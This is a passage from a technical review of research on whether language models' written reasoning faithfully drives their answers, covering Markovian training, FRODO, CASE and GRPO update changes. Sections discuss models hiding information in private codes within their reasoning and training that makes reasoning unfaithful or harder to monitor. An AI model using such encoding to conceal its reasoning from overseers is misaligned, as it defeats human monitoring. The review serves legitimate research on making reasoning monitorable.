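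The frozen copy's score has no effect on this result because it is the same for every text in the round and cancels out when the average is subtracted. In the published algorithm, the baseline therefore shows the model's progress since training began, and the comparison between texts for the same question determines how the model is updated.

### Accuracy without the question

Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on five tasks. They trained a comparison model the same way, except that it could still see the question when it predicted the answer. They also tried two variants of the Markovian training, one that dropped the second gradient term and another, expert iteration, that trained only on texts whose reward was well above the recent average.

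| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question hidden, no second term | Question hidden, expert iteration | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 61.6% | 63.3% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 46.6% | 53.2% | 68.7% |
| ARC Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 79.3% | 65.6% | 78.6% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 40.7% | 38.7% | 43.3% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 97.0% |
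| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 62.0% | 59.0% | 70.2% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average. Most of that came from MMLU, where the drop was 13.2 points. The average drop on the other four tasks was 1.2 points, and the differences on ARC, SVAMP and addition are within the margin of error.

Both variants beat the full method on GSM8K. Without the second gradient term, the Markovian model came within about a point of the model that saw the question, so hiding the question may reduce accuracy on GSM8K less than the main comparison suggests. The second term was much more useful on addition and MMLU. A variant labelled "Unnorm", presumably trained without the standardisation in step 4, averaged 67.2% over the five tasks, slightly more than the full method. Another, which compared each reward with a running average of past ones, fell to 0% on GSM8K and SVAMP. The choice of algorithm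 can therefore affect accuracy as much as whether the model sees the question.

The gains over the untrained model are probably smaller than they look. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although Llama 3.1 8B can certainly answer some of the questions without guessing. Much of the problem seems to be the token limit, which was 100 for GSM8K, 150 for MMLU and addition, and 50 for ARC and SVAMP. Training partly taught the model to reach an answer within these limits. In one question, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the model has to find the difference. The untrained model used up its tokens setting up the equation 10x = 120 and never solved it. The trained model divided 120 by 10, subtracted the result from 120 and gave the answer, 108. Given a long addition, the untrained model wrote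 general advice about adding numbers, while the trained model added them one at a time.

Results also varied between models. Qwen3 4B rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC, but only from 0% to 0.5% on the addition task that Llama had almost mastered.

In a different experiment, the model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote a 50-token state and predicted the article's next 100 tokens. The reported scores, which appear to be average log-probabilities per token, rose from −3.20 to −2.56 with the passage hidden, but only to −2.90 when the model could still read it. Access to the passage is very unlikely to have made prediction harder, so the difference more likely reflects how well each model happened to train. The same could be true of some smaller differences in the table above.

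### Damage to the reasoning text

To test whether the Markovian models depend more on their reasoning, Viteri and colleagues damaged the texts of both kinds of model. They deleted random tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut tokens from the beginning or the end. For Wikipedia, they measured how far the damage lowered the log-probability of the true continuation and subtracted the comparison model's drop from the Markovian model's:

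| Damage | 20% of the text | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens deleted | +0.46 | +1.00 | +1.26 |
| Characters replaced | +0.46 | +1.04 | +1.08 |
| End removed | +0.25 | +0.60 | +1.26 |
| Beginning removed | −0.01 | +0.28 | +1.26 |
| Digits replaced | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

A value of 1 means the damage cut the Markovian model's probability by an extra factor of about 2.7. Damaging digits had little effect, presumably because most encyclopedia text contains few of them.

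Some of this gap follows from the design of the test, although this is an inference that Viteri and colleagues do not make. When all the reasoning text is removed, the Markovian model has nothing left to work from, while the comparison model still has the passage. So the Markovian model would lose more even if training had not changed how either model used its reasoning. A fairer test would give both models the same access, for example by showing the question to both or neither.

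On the question-answering tasks, the same comparison used accuracy. These figures are the extra percentage points that the Markovian model lost, averaged over the five levels of damage:

| Task | Characters replaced | Tokens deleted | Digits replaced | End removed | Beginning removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | +32.0 | +42.4 | −0.4 | +6.9 | +43.9 | +25.0 |
| SVAMP | +15.4 | +20.4 | +8.1 | +7.6 | +4.6 | +11.2 |
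| GSM8K | +5.9 | +6.9 | −1.3 | +10.5 | +4.4 | +5.3 |
| MMLU | +5.6 | +12.4 | +0.4 | +3.8 | −0.1 | +4.4 |
| Adding 15 numbers | −1.6 | −0.3 | −4.3 | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.5 |

Addition is the exception, since the comparison model lost slightly more there. Viteri and colleagues suggest that it may have had trouble reconciling the correct numbers in the question with the garbled calculation. The two losses were close because a model of this kind can seldom add 15 numbers without writing anything down. The comparison model could therefore get little from the question alone, and it needed its reasoning text as much as the Markovian model did, even though it wasn't restricted to that text.

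By the same logic, the gap should be large where a model can answer directly from the question. A model can answer ARC's school science questions this way, and ARC has the largest gap. MMLU fits less well because its gap is small even though its questions mainly test recall.

The ARC figures also suggest that the important information in those texts may come early, since removing the beginning widened the gap far more than removing the end. If the model had reasoned first and concluded last, removing the end should have mattered more. Many of the 50-token texts may name the answer early and then justify it, but the table reports only differences between two models, which isn't enough to confirm this.

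### Private codes and plain answers

Training a model to pass everything through its text can encourage it to encode information there in ways people cannot read. For example, it might use a numbered list when the answer is "yes" and bullet points when it is "no". The risk is greater when the same network writes and reads the reasoning, because it can learn to produce and interpret the code at the same time.

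Viteri and colleagues argue that the KL penalty and the tendencies of gradient descent make such codes unlikely in practice. The penalty alone does little to discourage them. Suppose the frozen copy uses numbered lists and bullet points equally often, and the trained model always picks the one that signals its answer. This choice adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the KL divergence. Multiplied by 0.1, that gives a penalty of 0.07. If the text otherwise left the reader at 50% on a yes-or-no question, the code would raise the log-probability of the right answer by up to 0.69, ten times the penalty. This rough calculation leaves out the standardisation in step 4, which rescales the reward. A better reason to expect no code is that the model can write "the answer is yes", which the reader can already interpret.

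Viteri and colleagues gave other models the texts Llama wrote during training on GSM8K. As the texts became more useful to Llama, they also became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In a similar test on Wikipedia, Mistral's texts helped Llama. A subtle code private to Llama would not have helped GPT-2, so these results are evidence against elaborate codes.

They do not count against text that merely states the answer. This is also an inference, but the published samples support it. The frog text ends by saying that the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds, and the addition text includes "The answer is 761". Even GPT-2 can assign a higher probability to a number that has just appeared in the text. Testing whether the steps themselves are useful to other models would require removing every statement of the answer before passing the text on, as Garcia did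 in his corruption tests.

Copying could also explain why the model lost about half of its correct answers when 20% of the characters in the addition texts were replaced. Viteri and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of every digit in the calculation. But most of these sums have three digits, and if each digit has an 80% chance of being unchanged, the chance that all three are unchanged is 0.8³, or 51%. A model that ignored the calculation and copied the stated answer would therefore fail about as often.

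A 2025 experiment, *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, tested whether a model trained with the question visible hid information in the wording of its reasoning. It used 10,000 correct solutions to maths problems, written by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them, and the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was then trained to imitate either the originals or the paraphrases. If the original wording had carried hidden information, the paraphrases should have taught the model less. Accuracy on the MATH dataset was almost the same with either training set.

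In the discussion of the post, the experimenter estimated that hidden information could account for at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 percentage points, if the paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any code. Reasoning as a whole accounted for more than 50 points.

Commenters objected that a paraphraser that always changes one pattern into the same other pattern would preserve the code in a new form, which the model could learn again. They also suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might recognise and keep habits it shares with a closely related model, and that the task might have given the model no reason to hide anything, since the maths problems were harmless and the model could write at length. Paraphrasing the text piece by piece gave slightly worse results. Accuracy fell in an exploratory test that paraphrased the reasoning as the model wrote it, but cutting the text into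 pieces had already lowered accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence against heavy use of simple codes in that model, but it cannot rule out codes in a Markovian model, for which the text is the only channel.

### Post-hoc text under the restriction

A model can also satisfy the restriction by repeating the question in its state. If the state is "There are three boxes of 12 pens and 5 loose ones", a model can work out 41 from it even though it contains no reasoning. Similarly, in the Wikipedia sample, the trained model labelled its state "Compressed text" and filled it with a shortened version of the article's opening sentences. That is a sensible way to predict an article, but it summarizes the input rather than explaining how the model reached a prediction. A limit of 100 or 150 tokens still leaves enough room to restate a short question.

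*Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, an earlier abstract of the work, claims that a model that can predict later text must have used its reasoning to understand the context. This is nearly true by construction for the answering step, where the model has only its reasoning and its general knowledge to go on.

In a more careful version presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Viteri and colleagues write that the restriction ensures that the text is sufficient for the answer, but not that it mirrors the model's internal computation. A model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct. The text would then be post-hoc even though the final answer depended entirely on it.

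They consider this unlikely because of the KL penalty and the limit on length. They also argue that a model cannot solve a hard problem in the passes it spends reading the question, so it has to work the problem out in its reasoning. This argument is convincing for the sum of 15 numbers, which the untrained model almost never got right. It is much less convincing for school science questions, because in earlier experiments models often had the right answer before they wrote anything. On those questions, even with the restriction, the model could go straight from the question to the sentence in its reasoning that states the answer, and the steps around that sentence would have no effect.

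To find this out, researchers would have to change a step while the model is still writing, with the question in its context, and check whether its final answer changes. Viteri and colleagues corrupted only finished reasoning, so their tests measure how the model reads its reasoning, not how it wrote it.

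## Blocking the path from question to answer with attention masks and counterfactual training

Viteri and colleagues removed the question before their models answered. Other researchers leave it in the input and try to make the model answer from its reasoning. They either block the answer's attention to the question or train the model on examples with altered questions or reasoning.

### FRODO: one model to reason and another to answer

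Paul and colleagues, who swapped the reasoning about Vulcan and Neptune to separate the two paths, applied that test to twelve language models. They measured each effect as a loss of accuracy. If Q′ is the altered question and C′ the reasoning that goes with it, then

indirect effect = accuracy(Q, C) − accuracy(Q, C′)

direct effect = accuracy(Q, C) − accuracy(Q′, C)

They call these effects "natural" when the model under test wrote the reasoning and "controlled" when GPT-4 wrote it. On GSM8K, ChatGPT had a natural indirect effect of 56 points and a direct effect of 1. GPT-4's were 21 and 30, because it often treated the swapped reasoning as a mistake and worked out the right answer.

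The indirect effect also shrank as problems got longer. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 67 points on two-step problems to 38 on six-step ones. Paul and colleagues read this as a decline in faithfulness, but part of the fall may only be because the model solves fewer long problems and so has less accuracy to lose.

To strengthen the indirect effect, they built FRODO, which divides the work between two small models. The first, the inference module, writes the reasoning. They trained it to prefer correct reasoning over reasoning that was irrelevant or led to another answer. The training method was direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one.

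The second model, the reasoning module, reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer. Its training combines three losses. Here C leads to the right answer A, and C′ leads to a different answer A′:

- **Standard loss:** −log p(A | Q, C), which rewards the right answer after the right reasoning.
- **Counterfactual loss:** −log p(A′ | Q, C′), which rewards the other answer after the other reasoning, although the question is the same.
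- **Margin loss:** a penalty unless the model's raw score for A is at least 1 higher after C than after C′. (The published formula has the opposite sign, apparently a misprint.)

With a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on StrategyQA, swapping the reasoning lowered FRODO's accuracy by 39.9 points, compared with 34.6 points for FRODO without the counterfactual loss and 32.2 points for ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning texts. FRODO was also more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, at 82.1% against 65.1%.

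All three losses include the question Q among the inputs, so the model can still answer directly from it. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) has the same limitation. It penalizes a model for keeping the same answer when the logic of its reasoning is altered. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instead aims for reasoning that lets a second model predict how the first would answer altered questions.

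### CASE: four versions of each training example

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) combined counterfactual training with an attention mask. They trained a single model, which both reasons and answers, on four versions of each example. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the reasoning, and they kept its original solutions only when the answer was right.

One ARC-Challenge question asks which change in Earth's surface is most directly related to the water cycle. The options are (A) deposition of sediments, (B) uplifting of a mountain, (C) formation of ocean trenches and (D) movement of tectonic plates. The right answer is A. With invented reasoning texts, its four versions would look like this:

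| Dataset | Question | Reasoning | Answer | Tokens that carry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | As asked | Rivers wear away rock and drop the pieces elsewhere, which is deposition. | A | Reasoning and answer |
| Counterfactual reasoning | As asked | Water seeps into the crust and makes the plates slide. | D | Answer |
| Misleading question | As asked, plus "An MIT professor believes the answer is D" | Rivers wear away rock and drop the pieces elsewhere, which is deposition. | A | Answer |
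| Empty question | Options only | Rivers wear away rock and drop the pieces elsewhere, which is deposition. | A | Answer |

A token carries loss if training adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. The full loss is the sum over the four datasets:

−log p(C | Q) − log p(A | Q, C) − log p(A′ | Q, C′) − log p(A | Q′, C) − log p(A | no question, C)

The standard examples train the model to write reasoning and answer from it, while the counterfactual examples penalize it for ignoring the reasoning. Across the two datasets, the same question has answer A half the time and D half the time, so a model that used only the question could do no better than assign each answer a probability of 0.5.

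The misleading questions teach the model to keep its answer when only the professor's remark has changed, and the empty ones teach it to answer without the question. Wang and colleagues compute no loss on the reasoning in the last three datasets because they don't want the model to learn to write it. Otherwise, the counterfactual examples would train the model to argue for wrong answers.

The reasoning in the misleading examples comes from the standard dataset, so it was written without the professor's remark. The model learns to disregard the remark once the reasoning is finished, but not how to reason when the remark is there from the start. The remark could still change the reasoning, and the answer would then follow that reasoning.

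The paper also connects the losses to information theory. It shows that I(Q; A | C), which is near zero when reasoning is complete, can't exceed the average divergence between the answer distributions for two questions that share the same reasoning. Training only rewards the model for giving the same answer with and without the professor's remark, rather than minimizing that divergence directly. This covers a narrow sample of the ways questions can differ.

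Two other results give lower bounds on how much information the reasoning contains about the answer. These bounds describe the training data, where the amount of information is fixed, so lowering the loss tightens the bound without increasing the information. The theory explains why these losses are sensible choices, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model uses its reasoning.

### How the mask works

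The mask applies only after training, when the model begins its answer. Attention computes its weights from a score for each earlier position. Suppose an answer position gives a question token a score of 2 and two reasoning tokens scores of 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The mask changes the question token's score to minus infinity, so its weight becomes 0 and the reasoning tokens' weights rise to about 0.73 and 0.27.

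CASE blocks attention from every answer position to every masked question token, in every layer. The reasoning positions could attend to the question as usual while the model wrote them, and their hidden states are unchanged.

The mask leaves part of the prompt visible when the model generates its answer. In multiple-choice tasks, it hides the question but not the options, since the model needs them to turn a conclusion into a letter. StrategyQA answers are "true" or "false", and without access to the statement the model may be unable to determine which of the two its reasoning supports, so the mask hides only 80% of the question's tokens.

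### Faithfulness scores on three models

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four benchmarks, with 500 questions from each. They used four measures:

- **Filler:** the share of answers that change when dots replace the reasoning.
- **Early answering:** the area over the curve when they cut the reasoning short.
- **Controlled indirect effect:** the share of answers that change when they swap in counterfactual reasoning.
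- **Controlled direct effect:** the share of answers that change when they swap in a counterfactual question and keep the reasoning.

The direct effect should be low, and the other three measures should be high. The last two have the same names as FRODO's measures but count changed answers instead of lost accuracy. They therefore include switches from one wrong answer to another, which accuracy misses, but also changes that happen by chance because the model samples its answers.

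The combined score is a geometric mean:

(filler × early answering × indirect effect × (1 − direct effect))^(1/4)

| Combined score, untreated model → CASE | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.165 → 0.646 | 0.279 → 0.637 | 0.401 → 0.674 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.297 → 0.650 | 0.332 → 0.611 | 0.467 → 0.688 |
| StrategyQA | 0.543 → 0.723 | 0.598 → 0.700 | 0.631 → 0.727 |
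| LogiQA | 0.563 → 0.700 | 0.542 → 0.708 | 0.692 → 0.759 |

CASE scored highest in all 12 cases, on average 37% above the best alternative in each case. The alternatives were the untreated model, FRODO and two other fine-tuning methods. CASE's accuracy averaged 74.9%, compared with 74.8% for the most accurate alternative in each case. The untreated models averaged 70.3%, but they had no training on these benchmarks.

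The sample texts that Wang and colleagues published are less convincing. The untreated Llama model chose D on the water-cycle question, and they attribute this to a shortcut from question to answer. But the model's reasoning had already linked the water cycle to the movement of tectonic plates, so D followed from a bad argument. The model trained with FoCus, one of the other fine-tuning methods, showed a clearer mismatch. On a question about fossils, it reasoned that students could work out relative age but not exact age, and then chose "the exact age of the fossils".

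### Training alone and the mask alone

Separating the two parts of CASE shows where the gain comes from. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy:

| | Accuracy | Filler | Early answering | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
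| Mask only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

The mask alone, on a model with no extra training, achieved 96% of the full improvement. The other models and benchmarks are similar. These are averages over all 12 cases, calculated from the published scores:

| | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 70.3% | 0.459 |
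| Training only | 74.9% | 0.443 |
| Mask only | 69.4% | 0.652 |
| Both | 74.9% | 0.685 |

Roughly speaking, the accuracy came from the training and the faithfulness score from the mask. Training alone lowered the combined score in 7 of the 12 cases. On ARC-Easy it cut Qwen3-8B's direct effect from 0.404 to 0.148, as intended, but it also cut the filler score from 0.542 to 0.044. The trained model followed a full argument when it had one, but when it had only dots, it nearly always gave the same answer as before. Training never discouraged this because none of the four datasets contains an example without reasoning. The result also illustrates Pearl's point about aspirin, that the size of a direct effect depends on the value at which the mediator is held fixed.

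As with the damage tests on Markovian models, the design of the tests at least partly explains the mask's large effect on the filler and early-answering scores. This is an inference that Wang and colleagues don't discuss. When dots replace the reasoning and the mask hides the question, the answer position can attend to little except the options and the dots, so many answers will change whether or not the model normally uses its reasoning.

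On ARC-Easy, these two tests account for most of Llama's rise from 0.165 to 0.646. The indirect effect barely changed because it was already 0.962 before any treatment. The high scores describe the model with the mask on, which is how people would use it. They are weak evidence that the model has learned to rely on its reasoning. Stronger evidence would be scores that stayed high with the mask off.

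The transfer results have the same problem. Wang and colleagues trained on one benchmark and tested on another, in six combinations of model and task. CASE averaged 0.650, against 0.366 for the untreated models, and none of the three rival methods did better than the untreated models. But the mask works on any benchmark without training. Llama trained on StrategyQA scored 0.614 on ARC-Easy, slightly below the 0.627 it scored with the mask and no training. For the other two models, training on StrategyQA added about 0.05 to the score from the mask.

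### A larger direct effect on StrategyQA

On StrategyQA, CASE made the direct effect worse for two of the three models, raising it from 0.382 to 0.480 for Llama and from 0.198 to 0.366 for Qwen. For the DeepSeek model, it fell from 0.224 to 0.178. The mask caused the increases, since training alone reduced the direct effect to 0.226 for Llama, 0.172 for Qwen and 0.082 for the DeepSeek model. FRODO did far better on this measure, with a direct effect of 0.050 for Llama, but CASE still had the higher combined score because of its results on the filler and early-answering tests.

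Wang and colleagues then varied how much of the question the mask hid from the trained Llama model:

| Share of question hidden | Accuracy | Filler | Early answering | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.8% | 0.326 | 0.222 | 0.226 |
| 20% | 72.0% | 0.566 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| 50% | 74.4% | 0.852 | 0.496 | 0.294 |
| 80% | 76.6% | 0.930 | 0.679 | 0.480 |
| 100% | 71.4% | 0.950 | 0.739 | 0.650 |

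They chose 80% partly because it gave the best accuracy, 76.6%, compared with 73.0% at 70% and 73.8% at 90%. The same 80% scores appear in the main results, so the reported 76.6% is probably partly due to luck.

Hiding more of the question made the answer more sensitive to it, which seems odd. Wang and colleagues explain that a model that can't see the statement has trouble keeping the right true-or-false decision when its input changes. But instability alone should not produce a direct effect of 0.650, which means that 65% of answer pairs differed. With the whole question hidden, 71.4% of answers were right. If the answer depended only on the reasoning text, two answers drawn after the same text would both be right at least 51% of the time, so at most 49% of pairs could differ.

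When the researchers swapped the question, something besides the words of the reasoning must have changed, most likely the hidden states. If the model processes the old reasoning after a new question, it computes new hidden states at the reasoning positions, and the mask allows the answer tokens to attend to them.

### What the hidden states still carry

The mask guarantees less than the restriction that Viteri and colleagues imposed. If H stands for the hidden states at the reasoning positions, then with the whole question masked and no options left in view,

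p(A | Q, H) = p(A | H)

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that H can contain more information than the text C, and they count all of that information as part of the reasoning. But information that never appears in C belongs to the direct path.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, describes the same leak under a similar mask. Information from the question still reaches the answer in two hops, through the tokens in between. In CASE, every reasoning token can relay information this way.

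*MEMENTO* (2026) indicates how much information these states can carry. Its models write a short summary after each block of reasoning, and a mask then hides the block from everything that follows. When the researchers kept the summaries word for word but recomputed their hidden states without the masked blocks, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so the original states had carried information that the words did not.

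Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied one hidden state at a time from a written solution into a run where the model had to answer the same GSM8K problem immediately. For over 99% of problems, including most of those where the written solution was wrong, at least one copied state led to the right answer. This doesn't prove that the states contain the solution, because the researchers tried many positions and layers for each problem and the model could still read the question. After some copies, the model also wrote out full reasoning before answering, so in those cases the copied state may have prompted it to reason rather than supplied the result.

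The visible options could also relay information from the question to the answer, because they normally come after the question and their states can absorb it. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), blocking the options from attending to the passage before them lowered the average accuracy of 21 models from 69% to 42%. Much of what the models knew about the passage therefore reached the answer through the options. The CASE mask leaves a similar route open, but nobody has measured how much information passes through it. The options also contain clues of their own, since *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models beat chance when they see only the options.

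Training with a mask can even teach a model to hide information in its states. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) did this deliberately. During training, later text could attend to a few special tokens but not to the prompt before them, so the model learned to pack the prompt into those tokens' states. CASE applies its mask only after training, so the mask can't teach the model to do this. Jia and colleagues apply a similar mask only while they update the weights.

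How much leaks through probably varies with the task. In the thyroid experiment by Bürger and colleagues, the hidden states seemed to carry a little influence from the thyroxine query and almost none from the patient's sex. On ARC-Easy, swapping the question while keeping the reasoning text in place changed only one of the masked Llama model's 500 answers, so whatever its hidden states carried had almost no effect there.

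### Deleting the question instead

The simplest way to stop this leak is to delete the question and recompute the states from the reasoning text. Wang and colleagues tried this with the same trained Llama model:

| | Accuracy | Filler | Early answering | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, question masked | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |
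| ARC-Easy, question deleted | 93.8% | 0.374 | 0.066 | 0.994 | 0.202 | 0.374 |

On ARC-Challenge, the combined score was 0.650 with the mask and 0.444 with deletion. The paper concludes that masking is better because it keeps the states the model formed while it could attend to the question.

But the scores for deletion are hard to believe. Once the question is deleted, swapping it for another can't affect the answer, so the direct effect should reflect only random sampling. If 93.8% of answers are right, two answers drawn after the same text should differ at most 12% of the time, not the reported 20%. The researchers may have changed the answer options along with the question, or measured this effect with the question still in place. Until someone explains the figure, the comparison is weak evidence of which method is more faithful. The discrepancy also casts some doubt on the StrategyQA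 argument above, which relies on the same measure.

The accuracy figures don't have this problem. Deleting the question instead of masking it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on ARC-Easy and 1.2 points on ARC-Challenge (three and six questions out of 500). On these science questions, with the answer options visible, the model could answer almost as well from the words of its reasoning as from the hidden states behind them.

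## Changing the reinforcement learning update so that it favours the reasoning path

Masking or deleting the question before a model answers constrains the model only while the mask or deletion is in place. Jia and colleagues instead tried to build a preference for the reasoning path into the weights. They changed the reinforcement learning update, then let the trained model see the question as it answered.

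### How rewarding correct answers can strengthen a shortcut

They started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training reasoning models. As in the training of Markovian models, the model writes several responses to the same question, and the software standardizes their rewards, which are usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standardized reward is called the response's "advantage", and the software adjusts the weights in roughly this direction:

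advantage × ∇[ln p(C | Q) + ln p(A | Q, C)]

A positive advantage makes both the reasoning C and the answer A more likely, and strengthens whatever computation produced them. Suppose the question Q contains a hint that is usually right, and the model writes a muddled calculation that leaves out the hint, then answers with the hinted number. If the hint is right, the response earns the reward. The first term then makes the model more likely to write calculations that leave out the hint, and the second strengthens the answer's use of it. A response that mentioned the hint would have earned the same reward.

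Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found signs of this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. They cut the reasoning short at every token and tracked how much the probability of the final answer changed. By this measure, the reasoning became less important on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

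They then trained the model on the same tasks without any reasoning. On tasks where the written reasoning had scored low on both measures, the model that answered directly was about 5 points more accurate than the one that reasoned. On tasks where the reasoning had scored high on either measure, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. Reinforcement learning had therefore improved accuracy on some tasks without the model using its written reasoning.

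This does not always happen. Fu and colleagues found more causal chains after reinforcement learning, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that the first 300 steps of ordinary training often made reasoning easier to monitor. The gains depended on the training data and were largest when it included instruction-following tasks. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers compared the starting model with the best checkpoint from that period.

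Xiong and colleagues also found that in the more monitorable checkpoints, the answer attended more to the question and less to the reasoning. This complicates the case for weakening the direct path from question to answer. But their main tests changed the question and checked whether the reasoning revealed the effect of the change. As they acknowledge, a model could score well on such tests by following the question closely without relying on its reasoning.

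*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports that penalizing a property of a model's output can also suppress that property in its reasoning.

### Measures that work without a planted hint

Jia and colleagues wanted to determine which path a model uses on any task, with or without a hint. They measured sufficiency by the entropy H(A | C) under an outside model, and used both attention masks and gradients to measure completeness and necessity.

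With masks, they compare the model's answer probabilities before and after blocking part of its input. The comparison uses the KL divergence. If p is the normal distribution over answers and r the distribution under the mask, then

D(p ‖ r) = Σ p(A) ln [p(A) / r(A)]

Suppose the model normally gives the answer 41 a probability of 0.9 and 43 a probability of 0.1, and the mask changes both to 0.5. The divergence is 0.37. KL-DE (direct effect) is the divergence when the mask stops the answer from attending to the question, and it should be low. KL-Nec (necessity) is the divergence when the mask stops the answer from attending to the reasoning, and it should be high.

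Like the mask in CASE, KL-DE misses the part of the direct path that runs through the hidden states at the reasoning positions.

With gradients, they measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token's vector. If gₜ is the size of the gradient at token t, then

Grad-DE = sum of gₜ over the question / sum of gₜ over the whole text

Grad-Nec = sum of gₜ over the reasoning / sum of gₜ over the whole text

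A change to a question token can reach the answer through the hidden states of the reasoning, so Grad-DE includes the leak that the mask misses. But Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are shares of a total, so a longer text can change them. Suppose the gradients add up to 1 over the question, 2 over the reasoning and 1 over the answer. Grad-DE is then 0.25 and Grad-Nec is 0.50. If the reasoning becomes twice as long and no token becomes more or less important, the figures change to 0.17 and 0.67, and the model looks more faithful only because it wrote more.

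Jia and colleagues checked the measures on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four language models acting as judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but KL-Nec incorrectly ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher.

One possible reason is that the prompt already contains the hinted answer. A model that normally reaches that answer through its reasoning could still give it with the reasoning masked, so its KL-Nec would be low.

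This validation is weak because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would still have an even chance of ranking two models correctly. The statistically significant differences show that the two models differ on each measure, but not that the measures track faithfulness.

KL-DE has another problem when a model is almost certain of its answer. The divergence is then about −ln r(A), where r(A) is the answer's masked probability. It doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 if r(A) falls from 1% to 0.01%, although the answer is very unlikely in both cases. On a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE varied erratically with the model's uncertainty while Grad-DE changed more smoothly, so they rely mainly on the gradient measures.

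### Four ways to change the update

After the model has written its responses, GRPO runs the model over them again to calculate the gradients. All four of Jia and colleagues' methods act during this step and leave the responses, rewards and advantages unchanged.

An **update mask** blocks attention from answer positions to question positions during the reinforcement learning update, as CASE does when a model answers. The answer's error signal can then strengthen only routes that pass through the reasoning positions. One drawback is that the model wrote its response with the question visible but learns from a run in which the answer can't attend to it. The mask might also train the reasoning positions to carry the hint in their hidden states, much as gist tokens learn to carry a prompt.

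A **gradient mask** avoids the mismatch by leaving the run unchanged. The answer attends to the question as usual, but the software treats those attention scores as constants when it calculates the gradients. This prevents the update from directly strengthening this attention, but also from directly weakening it.

**CoT Gradient.** This lets only the reasoning positions contribute to the change in the weights. For a layer with inputs X, weights W and bias b, the calculation becomes

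Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

Here m is 1 at reasoning positions and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and sg(W) means the software treats W as a constant. The output Y is unchanged. The answer's error signal still reaches the reasoning positions, which can learn to supply what the answer needs, but the answer positions no longer learn directly to look for the hint. The barrier is incomplete because every position shares the same weights, so what the model learns at the reasoning positions can also change how its answers use the question.

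**FACT** (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training). This disturbs the question during the update:

1. Run the model on the finished text and calculate the loss.
2. Find how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in the question's hidden states.
3. Shift every number by a fixed amount ε, up or down according to the sign of that response.
4. Run the model again with the shifted states and update the weights from the new loss.

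The shift makes the question a less reliable source for the answer but leaves the words of the reasoning unchanged. In the experiments on arithmetic modulo 97, small transformers learned to rely on the written step when most of the noise was in the question, and FACT adds such noise deliberately. However, the shift may also disturb the reasoning positions, since they attend to the altered question too.

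The methods differ greatly in the computing resources they need. In this table, s is the length of the text in tokens, L the number of layers, d the size of a hidden state and h the number of attention heads. FACT starts at layer ℓ.

| Method | Extra computation grows with | Extra memory grows with | Works with FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | s² × h × L | s² × h × L | No |
| Gradient mask | s² × h × L | s² × h × L | No |
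| CoT Gradient | s × d² × L | s × d × L | Yes |
| FACT | s × d² × (L − ℓ) | question length × d | Yes |

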